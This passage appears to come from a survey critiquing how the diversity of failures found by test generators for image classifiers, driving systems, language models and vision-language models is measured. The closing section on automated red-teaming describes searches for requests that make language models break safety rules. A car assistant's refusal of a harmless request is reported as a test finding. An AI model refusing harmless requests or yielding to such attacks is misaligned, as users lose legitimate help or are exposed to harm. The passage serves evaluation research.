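| DeepTheia | activations of an accurate network | 225 | 263 | 0.028 |
| DeepTheia | activations of a poorly trained network | 278 | 357 | 0.169 |
| DeepTheia | activations of VGG-16 | 272 | 346 | 0.052 |

With VGG-16, DeepTheia filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS on any of its maps. But most of that lead existed before DeepTheia generated anything, since the ordinary test images already filled 272 cells on the VGG-16 map and only 93 on the map of discontinuity against boldness. DeepTheia filled 74 more cells than the test images, while DeepHyperion-CS filled 72 more on one map and 176 to 191 more on the others. VGG-16 seems to give the map axes along which digits naturally spread out, which is useful but isn't a result of the search.

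The poorly trained network filled the most cells. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider this a warning against relying on the number of filled cells. They explain that the network's features scatter similar digits over the map, and they cite the high impurity as confirmation. However, impurity also depends on how often a network fails. The poorly trained network had an accuracy of 88.12%, so if its failures were spread evenly over the cells, the impurity would be about 0.21 even on a sensible map. The measured value for the test images was 0.196. The network under test in that row was probably the poorly trained one, and if so, its high failure rate could explain most of the impurity.

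Cells with a single image also lower the average, because their impurity is always 0. About 40% of cells on the photograph maps held only one image, whichever network supplied the features.

There was no older illumination tool to compare with DeepTheia on photographs. DeepTheia ran for three hours on each of two classes, pizza and teddy bear, from 100 starting images. For pizza, it filled 185 cells on the VGG-16 map, fewer than the 272 filled by the training photographs. The impurity was 0.011, so images in the same cell nearly always produced the same result.

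The researchers also asked 80 people recruited online, half for digits and half for photographs, to compare groups of four images. One group came from a single cell and the other from four cells far apart on the map. In 78.25% of answers for each dataset, people found the images from the single cell more alike. Unlike the raters of DeepHyperion's features, these people had no part in designing the tool. But the distant cells made the task fairly easy, and a comparison with neighbouring cells would better show whether the borders between cells match differences that people can see.

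Retraining on half of the generated failures raised accuracy on the other half from 0% to over 99% for digits. For pizza, it rose to between 51% and 63%, but accuracy on the ordinary test images fell by about 2.5 percentage points. As in the earlier retraining experiments, near-copies and shared labels may explain part of the gain, because both halves could contain variations of the same image and all the digit failures were 5s. But the network did not become less accurate on ordinary digits, which suggests that it learned more than just to answer 5 more often.

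### Latent-space generators and replayed failures

Dola and colleagues report that CIT4DNN produces tests with more diverse features than earlier generators and is better at finding rare inputs that fail. Two years later, Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with CIT4DNN and two other latent-space tools: SINVAD, which looks for inputs near the border between classes, and Mimicry, which improves each input over many rounds. Across five datasets and ten networks, LATTE found more failures, and more varied ones, for the same effort. When every tool contributed the same number of failures, LATTE still had the largest number of distinct pairs of disagreeing answers on MNIST (see the section on measures).

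These results do not necessarily conflict. Dola and colleagues look at the features of the inputs, while the pairs describe the networks' answers. CIT4DNN might produce 8s of every thickness and slant that one network reads as a 3, giving a wide range of features but a single pair. LATTE might turn a few similar 8s into images that two networks confuse in ten different ways. In that case, an engineer collecting new training images would probably learn more from CIT4DNN's failures, and one choosing between two networks might prefer LATTE's.

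Test generators that use simulators have the same counting problem as image generators. They can reproduce one crash with a slightly different speed or starting position, so a raw total may count the same crash many times. Dynasto (March 2026) therefore counts clusters of failures as well as unique failures. DreamTest (October 2026) excludes exact replays of known failures. Both rules make it harder for a tool to score well by finding one crash repeatedly.

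### Scoring a generator on its own map

DeepHyperion fills the cells of a feature map, and its developers compared it with DeepJanus and DLFuzz by counting the cells in which each tool found failures. The other two tools had no information about those cells, so DeepHyperion would probably score higher even if its failures were no more varied in any other respect.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that an engineer who chooses boldness and rotation as features wants to know how the network handles bold and rotated digits. Reaching many combinations of the two is then the goal, and it hardly matters that DeepHyperion was built to do this. The recount of DeepJanus's discarded inputs also answers part of the objection, because it removes one unfair advantage and DeepHyperion still leads on digits.

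The comparison does not show that DeepHyperion's lead extends to properties that did not guide its search. Zohdinasab and colleagues could have tested this with their existing data. They ran a separate version of DeepHyperion for each pair of features, but reported each version's results only on the map that had guided it. They could have placed the digits from the version guided by rotation and boldness on the map of discontinuity against boldness, or on a map of smoothness, which no version used. If DeepHyperion still reached more cells than DeepJanus there, its failures would be more varied in a broader sense.

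The lead may not carry over in full. De Vita and colleagues' clusters grouped the same digits quite differently from DeepHyperion's features, so failures that fill many cells on the feature map could fall into only a few clusters. The comparison would be fairer if the failures of all the tools were pooled and then clustered, as Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues do for language-model applications, provided the clustering did not use the features that guided one of the tools.

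The sparseness scores come from the same maps, so they are not an independent check. They also favour DeepJanus on two of the three driving maps, where the failures in its final list were significantly further apart than those of DeepHyperion-CS. Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cells that DeepJanus reached. This is plausible, because a few failures in distant cells are enough for a high sparseness score.

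The problem is worse for DeepTheia, because that comparison used different axes for each tool. Cells on the VGG-16 map and cells on the map of rotation against boldness have no common size, so their respective counts of 346 and 289 cannot show which tool found more variety.

LATTE comes closest to avoiding the objection because it creates its images without using the networks under test, so its search cannot adapt to raise the number of disagreeing pairs. The measure still favors LATTE, since anchors from every other class should produce a wide range of confusions.

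### Images that no longer show the original class

A generator can also appear to find varied failures by producing images that no longer match their labels. DeepHyperion keeps the label 5 on an image of a 5 however many times it alters the image. Each change is small, but the changes can add up over many rounds. The first version checked only that the curve's points stayed inside the image and that the new digit differed from its parent. Zohdinasab and colleagues noticed that some of the thick 5s on their map form a loop and could pass for a 6 or a 9. A network that classifies such an image as a 6 may well be right, but the image still counts as a failure on the map.

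The effect of mislabelled images on measured diversity depends on where they lie in the map. In the human check of DeepJanus's failures, about a quarter of the images for the well-trained network no longer showed the original digit. If mislabelled images were that common and spread evenly over the map, they would hardly change the number of cells with failures, because a cell with ten failures would almost always contain a genuine one. But thick 5s with a closed loop probably share a few cells, and every failure recorded in those cells could be false. The error would also favour the tool that moves furthest from its seeds, because that tool reaches more cells and has more chances to turn one digit into another.

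DeepHyperion-CS limits the distance between an altered digit and its seed, which should reduce the problem. A fixed limit can't remove it, because changing a few pixels is enough to close the gap at the bottom of a 5 so that it looks like a 6. Having people label a sample of the failures from each part of the map would show how many cells contain only false failures.

Riccio and Tonella later studied invalid generated inputs directly. According to the DeepTheia paper, their study supports altering a model of the input, such as a digit's curves, to ensure that generated inputs are valid. For tools based on generative models, validity depends heavily on the quality of the model and its training data. But a valid image of a digit can still have the wrong label. When people checked images from DeepJanus, which alters curves, they saw a digit in every image, though it sometimes differed from the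 label.

DeepTheia uses a diffusion model because older generative models can produce invalid images. Its developers say that naming the class in the prompt guarantees the label. This claim is too strong, because a prompt guides the model but does not ensure that the image shows, for example, a recognisable pizza. Participants in their study judged which images were alike but did not judge what the images showed.

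LATTE has a similar problem because it deliberately moves a seed towards another class, and a 4 moved far enough towards a 9 becomes a 9. Duan and colleagues limit the movement, measure how far each result has drifted from its seed, and report that the drift is low. Low drift is reassuring for most images, but not for pairs such as 4 and 9, which differ by a short stroke.

The effect of a change in an image's true label also depends on the oracle. When LATTE tests a single network, a failure is any change from the network's answer on the seed. Duan and colleagues describe these changes as unstable decisions, not proven errors. When two networks disagree about a recognisable digit, at least one of them must be wrong, whichever digit it is. A change of true label therefore harms a comparison of pairs less than a comparison of single networks, although an image that shows no clear digit can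 still produce a meaningless disagreement.

The driving inputs have no labels that could become wrong. The test checks whether the car stays in its lane, and the tools reject roads that cross themselves or leave the simulator's area. A road might still have a bend too sharp for any driver, but it is still a road, so the objection applies less to the driving results than to the digit results. In the driving test, however, DeepJanus matched illumination search on two of three maps once its discarded inputs were counted. Illumination search therefore has its clearest lead on digits, where the labels are least certain.

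### Rankings on measures the generators do not optimize

The table lists the main comparisons and whether each ranking has support from a measure that the winning tool's search does not raise directly.

| Generator | Compared with | Diversity measure | Result | Holds on another measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | DLFuzz | Average distance from a printed digit | 10.6 against 9.9 | Partly. The search rewards a different distance, but this one does not measure spread |
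| DeepHyperion | DeepJanus and DLFuzz, digits | Cells with failures | More cells on all three maps | Not tested on maps that did not guide the search |
| DeepHyperion | DeepJanus, driving | Cells with failures | 53.4 against about 5 on one map | Doubtful. DeepJanus later matched DeepHyperion-CS on two of three maps when all its inputs counted |
| DeepHyperion-CS | DeepHyperion | Cells with failures | More cells on five of six maps | Not tested on maps that did not guide the search |
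| DeepHyperion-CS | DeepJanus's final list, driving | Distance between cells with failures | DeepJanus higher on two of three maps | No. The ranking by number of cells reverses |
| DeepTheia | DeepHyperion-CS | Filled cells, with different axes for each tool | 346 with VGG-16 against at most 289 | No. The counts are not comparable |
| CIT4DNN | Earlier generators | Diversity of input features | More diverse | Unclear, since the search is designed to cover combinations of features |
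| LATTE | Three latent-space generators, MNIST | Pairs of disagreeing answers in equal-sized samples | Most pairs | Partly. The search never consults the answers, but its anchors cover all other classes |
| BayesWarp | The maximum of nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 | Wrong classes per seed | About eight or nine | No. The search targets each wrong class in turn |

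## Studies of language and vision-language models

Failures are harder to compare when the inputs are sentences. Suppose one driver asks a car assistant built on a language model (a neural network that generates text) to "turn off the light in the back", another says "it's too bright behind me", and nothing happens in either case. The two requests share hardly any words but may have failed for the same reason. Nearly identical requests can also fail for different reasons, for example if the assistant picks the wrong light in one case and refuses to act in the other.

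A sentence embedding places texts with similar meanings close together, so it can match paraphrases. But it also groups requests on the same topic, such as lights, even if they failed in different ways. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, observe that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group failures by topic and mix different kinds of error. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had a similar problem with photographs and added the true and predicted classes to their image features, but a free-text reply has no class to add.

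The oracle also changes, because an open question has no single correct reply. Testers often use another language model as the judge. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on three tasks and reported F1 scores of 0.79 for unsafe replies, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car controls. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the judge catches most failures and raises few false alarms.

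False alarms can make failures look more varied, because they can occur anywhere in the input space. They distort the results most when a method finds few real failures. In one safety experiment, random testing found about 21 failures per run of roughly 900 tests. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable replies, about nine of those 21 failures would be false alarms.

### Rewarding distance from earlier failures

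Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues built the generator STELLAR-D to find varied failures. They tested how six language models responded to unsafe requests, and how four models performed in assistants for navigation and car controls. For each of these two tasks, they used an open-source assistant and a BMW prototype.

STELLAR-D searches combinations of features rather than text. The features describe a request's content (such as the type of venue), its style (such as politeness or slang) and its flaws (such as missing words). For example, a language model given "bar, Italian, rated 4, polite" writes a request for an Italian bar. The genetic algorithm NSGA-II then recombines and alters the features of earlier requests.

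The search favours requests that get poor replies. To keep the search varied, STELLAR-D uses DeepJanus's archive and random replacements, but measures distances between embeddings of the requests. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive, much as adaptive random testing does. An older version, STELLAR, has neither the archive nor the replacements.

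Sorokin and colleagues embedded each request in the pooled failures together with its reply. They then clustered the embeddings by repeatedly merging the closest groups, and chose the number of clusters with the best Silhouette score. Including the reply separates a refusal from a wrong answer to the same request. However, a reply that confirms an action reads the same whether or not the assistant carried it out.

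The table gives failures per two-hour run, averaged over the models tested, and cluster coverage in equal-sized samples:

| System | Failures, STELLAR-DS | Failures, random testing | Coverage, STELLAR | Coverage, STELLAR-DS | Coverage, random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to unsafe requests | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Car controls, open-source | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car controls, BMW | 147 | 144 | 95% | 96% | 96% |
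| Navigation, open-source | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |

STELLAR-DS had higher coverage than STELLAR on all five systems but found fewer failures. With unsafe requests, STELLAR found 207 failures per run. Average normalized entropy was 85% for STELLAR and 89% for both STELLAR-DS and random testing. STELLAR-DS's tie with random testing is less impressive because its archive rewards distance between requests, and the clusters are partly based on those requests.

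Comparing equal-sized samples also leaves out an advantage of the guided search. On the open-source navigation assistant, STELLAR-DS found nearly twice as many failures as random testing, so its full set of failures may well cover more clusters. On the two BMW prototypes, coverage was so close to 100% that it barely distinguished the methods.

A method designed to cover every combination of values for any four features had the lowest coverage on the open-source car controls, at 28%. It found 57 failures per run, more than STELLAR-DS, so covering combinations of input features did not produce varied failures on this system.

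Sorokin and colleagues also asked a BMW expert to examine clusters of failures from one car-control configuration. For this analysis, they added a language model's summary of each failure and a record of what had changed in the car. The expert looked at 20 tests per cluster and recommended merging related clusters, which left six failure types. The most common was ignoring part of a request, and the rarer ones included refusing a harmless request to "kill the fan".

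These types describe what went wrong, but not always why. The paper's examples of two types, unrequested actions and false confirmations, show the same reply to two requests that begin identically, so an engineer might find a single cause behind both.

### ProbeLLM and the number of failure clusters

ProbeLLM, a tool by Huang and colleagues, asks only questions with a definite answer, which makes responses easier to judge. A language model writes each question and can search the web or run Python code to establish the answer. When people checked a sample, they agreed with all of the automatic judge's verdicts but found only 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If a model fails on 29% of the questions, wrong reference answers could account for roughly a fifth of its failures.

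The tool alternates between two kinds of search. The broad search, called Macro, clusters the questions asked so far, shows the question-writing model a typical question from each cluster, and requests one on a different topic. The local search, called Micro, changes details of a single question to see whether the tested model also fails on close variants. In both, each new question becomes a branch of the question that led to it. ProbeLLM chooses which question v to develop further, among the branches of an earlier question u, by the highest value of

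E(v) / N(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N(v) is the number of follow-up questions tried from v, and E(v) is the number that the model failed. The constant β sets the weight given to questions with few follow-ups. If β is 0.5 and N(u) is 12, a question with six failures in ten follow-ups scores 0.85, while one with a single failure in two scores 1.06. ProbeLLM tries its next follow-up from the second question because that question's failure rate is still uncertain. It uses the same rule to choose between Macro and Micro.

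ProbeLLM groups the failures by type of error. A language model compares each wrong answer with the correct one and describes the mistake. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN. A language model then describes what the failures in each cluster have in common. It works from a few central failures and from failures near the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs serve the same purpose as SEDE's comparison of failing and passing images.

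The embedded text still includes the question, so clusters can still form around topics rather than kinds of mistake. For example, one cluster that Huang and colleagues highlight for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting, a phenomenon in spectroscopy.

Across twelve models, the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.864 with the error rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates have more diverse failures, and that the number of clusters is a meaningful signal of diversity. But every model received 500 questions from ProbeLLM, so a higher error rate also means more failures. As with test generators, more failures tend to produce more clusters, and HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size strengthens the effect. For example, 100 failures spread over 20 topics may leave most topics below the minimum, while 400 would put most of them above it.

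The figures for four of the models allow a rough check:

| Model | Failures in 500 questions | Failures in clusters | Clusters | Failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 108 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 149 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 191 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 239 | 19 | 12.6 |

The number of clustered failures more than doubles from the first row to the last, but the average cluster size changes little. Assuming one cluster for every 12 clustered failures, regardless of the model, gives 9, 12, 16 and 20 clusters. These are close to the actual numbers, so the number of clustered failures is enough to explain the number of clusters for these four models.

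A higher error rate does not always come with more clusters. In a separate comparison of older and newer models, Ministral 3 8B had 16 clusters with an error rate of 57%, while GPT-4o mini had 10 with an error rate of 63%. Ministral's failures may be more varied, but cluster counts also differ between experiments. GPT-5.2 had five clusters in that comparison and ten in another experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, even though its error rates were similar (29% and 32%). Since one model's count can double between experiments, a difference of six clusters between two models is weak evidence that one fails in more varied ways. Clustering the same number of failures from each model would help separate diversity from quantity.

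ProbeLLM's comparison with ordinary benchmarks is more convincing on this point. Llama's failures on benchmark questions formed four clusters containing 241 failures, while its failures on ProbeLLM's questions formed 19 clusters containing 239. The number of failures cannot explain this difference, but near-copies of questions might. Micro produced nearly half of the questions put to Llama, and several variants of one question could easily form a small, dense cluster.

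Huang and colleagues also repeated the clustering with 25 combinations of settings. If two failures shared a cluster under at least one combination, they shared one under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the model. The groups are therefore fairly stable, but the number of groups may not be, because the minimum cluster size ranged from 3 to 15 and a larger minimum usually produces fewer clusters.

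### Generated pictures of car interiors

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested models that caption pictures of a car's interior or answer questions about them. Their generator, ISU-Test, renders each picture from settings such as the driver's expression, the seat belt and the direction a child seat faces. A genetic algorithm changes the settings, favouring scenes that the model describes wrongly and that differ from earlier scenes.

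Because the settings are known, ISU-Test can check the answer to a question such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt without using a model as judge. It scores a caption by its similarity to a reference sentence built from a template, so an accurate caption can fail because of its wording.

Sorokin and Friedl embedded the failing scenes with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and grouped them with K-means. On the questions, ISU-Test and random search both covered at least 95% of the clusters for every model. They differed much more on captions:

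| Model | Coverage, ISU-Test | Coverage, random search | Entropy, ISU-Test | Entropy, random search | Failures, ISU-Test | Failures, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 38% | 93% | 80% | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 92% | 69% | 32 | 5 |
| Moondream2 | 79% | 74% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 84 | 48 |

The last two columns are approximate failures per run, calculated from the reported failure rates at a similarity threshold of 0.6. The study used a threshold of 0.65, so the actual numbers would be somewhat higher. For Gemini, ISU-Test covered 3.6 times as many clusters as random search but also found about seven times as many failures by this estimate. For Moondream2, where the two methods' failure counts were closest, their coverage was nearly equal. Sorokin and Friedl do not describe drawing equal-sized samples of failures, so ISU-Test's higher failure counts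 may explain much of its advantage in coverage.

The clusters are also based on the pictures, not on the model's answers. In the question-answering test, the failures of GPT-5 covered every cluster, with an entropy of 97% for ISU-Test. Yet most of the errors were of two kinds, if the reported percentages are shares of all errors. The most common was describing a happy driver as serious (43% with ISU-Test and 48% with random search), followed by getting the child seat's direction wrong (27% and 21%).

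To see whether the results carry over to real cars, the researchers recreated 53 of the generated scenes in a vehicle, with real people and a baby doll. At least two of the three annotators judged that each photograph matched its generated scene. One BMW prototype, ISU-Flash, was either right on both images in a pair or wrong on both for 89% of the features compared.

This agreement is limited evidence that errors on generated images recur on photographs, because the model gets most features right. ISU-Test made it fail on about 62% of scenes, counting a scene as a failure if any feature was wrong. If the twelve features were independent, this would correspond to an error rate of about 8% per feature. Two unrelated sets of answers with that error rate would agree about 85% of the time. A more useful figure would be the share of errors on generated images that recurred on the photographs.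 The 53 scenes also included tests that the model had passed, so they cannot show whether the failures would be equally varied in real cars.

### Starting questions and alteration rules as stand-ins for defects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EMBERS*, tested deep research systems, which split a question into parts, search the web repeatedly and combine what they find into an answer. The researchers first examined 384 failed attempts by hand. They looked for the earliest mistake in each attempt that the system never corrected, and sorted these mistakes into nine categories.

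Nearly two-thirds of the failures began while the system was splitting up the question, but none of the nine categories accounted for more than 18.8% of the failures. The failures were spread fairly evenly across the categories, with a normalized entropy of about 0.93. These categories probably reflect causes more closely than clusters of similar prompts do, because people traced each mistake through the system's steps. However, they did not test whether correcting the mistake would have led to the right answer.

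The generator EMBERS starts from questions that a system answered correctly three times. It uses nine rules based on the categories to alter either the question or one of the system's later searches. One rule replaces a name with an indirect description, and another adds true but irrelevant facts. A web search helps check that the correct answer stays the same.

Li and colleagues consider it hard to tell directly whether two failures have different causes, so EMBERS uses the starting question and the most recent rule as a stand-in. If two tests differ in either, it treats them as likely to expose different weaknesses. It keeps a passing test to alter again only if the system took more steps on it than on any earlier test with the same question and rule.

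This proxy can make one weakness look like many. One version of the WebSailor system had 756 starting questions, which with nine rules allow 6,804 question-rule pairs. If the system handles translated names badly, that weakness could appear under hundreds of starting questions. The merging rule of Wen and colleagues has the same problem because it also keeps failures from different starting inputs apart. The most recent rule may also not be responsible for a failure, since an earlier alteration could have made the question difficult.

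In their main comparison, Li and colleagues count failing tests instead of pairs. EMBERS found failures 3.21 times as fast as the strongest competing method. They warn that more failures do not necessarily mean more distinct defects, so this result is not evidence that EMBERS finds a wider variety of failures.

### Variety in automated red-teaming

Red-teamers search for requests that make a model break its safety rules. Repetition is a familiar problem in automated searches. According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a search guided by a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one effective family of attacks.

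Rainbow Teaming (2024) uses a form of illumination search on a grid of risk categories and attack styles. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the same two properties but trains several attacking models, because a single attacker tends to cover only some of the styles and categories.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a tool for testing agents, reached all nine risk categories and all twelve strategies in its grid within its first 500 successes. It filled more than 95 of the 108 possible combinations in one set of tests and more than 65 in the other. If successes were spread evenly at random over the grid, 250 of them would fill about 97 combinations. The lower count in the second set therefore suggests that its successes were concentrated in some combinations, although some combinations may be harder to fill.

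A full grid can still contain a single weakness. If the same approach works in all nine risk categories, it fills nine cells.

An attacker that repeats one effective attack can succeed every time, so a success rate does not show whether attacks are repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore tracks the distribution of attacks as well as their success rate. It cites earlier findings that repeated training on a narrowing set of outputs can eliminate the rarer kinds of output.

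In the unsafe-request tests that Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues ran on the model gpt-oss-120b, STELLAR found 155 failures per run and random testing found 21, but STELLAR's failures were considerably less varied. In samples of equal size, they covered 25% of the clusters and had an entropy of 61%, compared with 54% and 85% for random testing. STELLAR-DS recovered part of the difference, with a coverage of 42% and an entropy of 78%. Even the undiversified search found failures in more than one cluster, since a single cluster would have given an entropy of zero.
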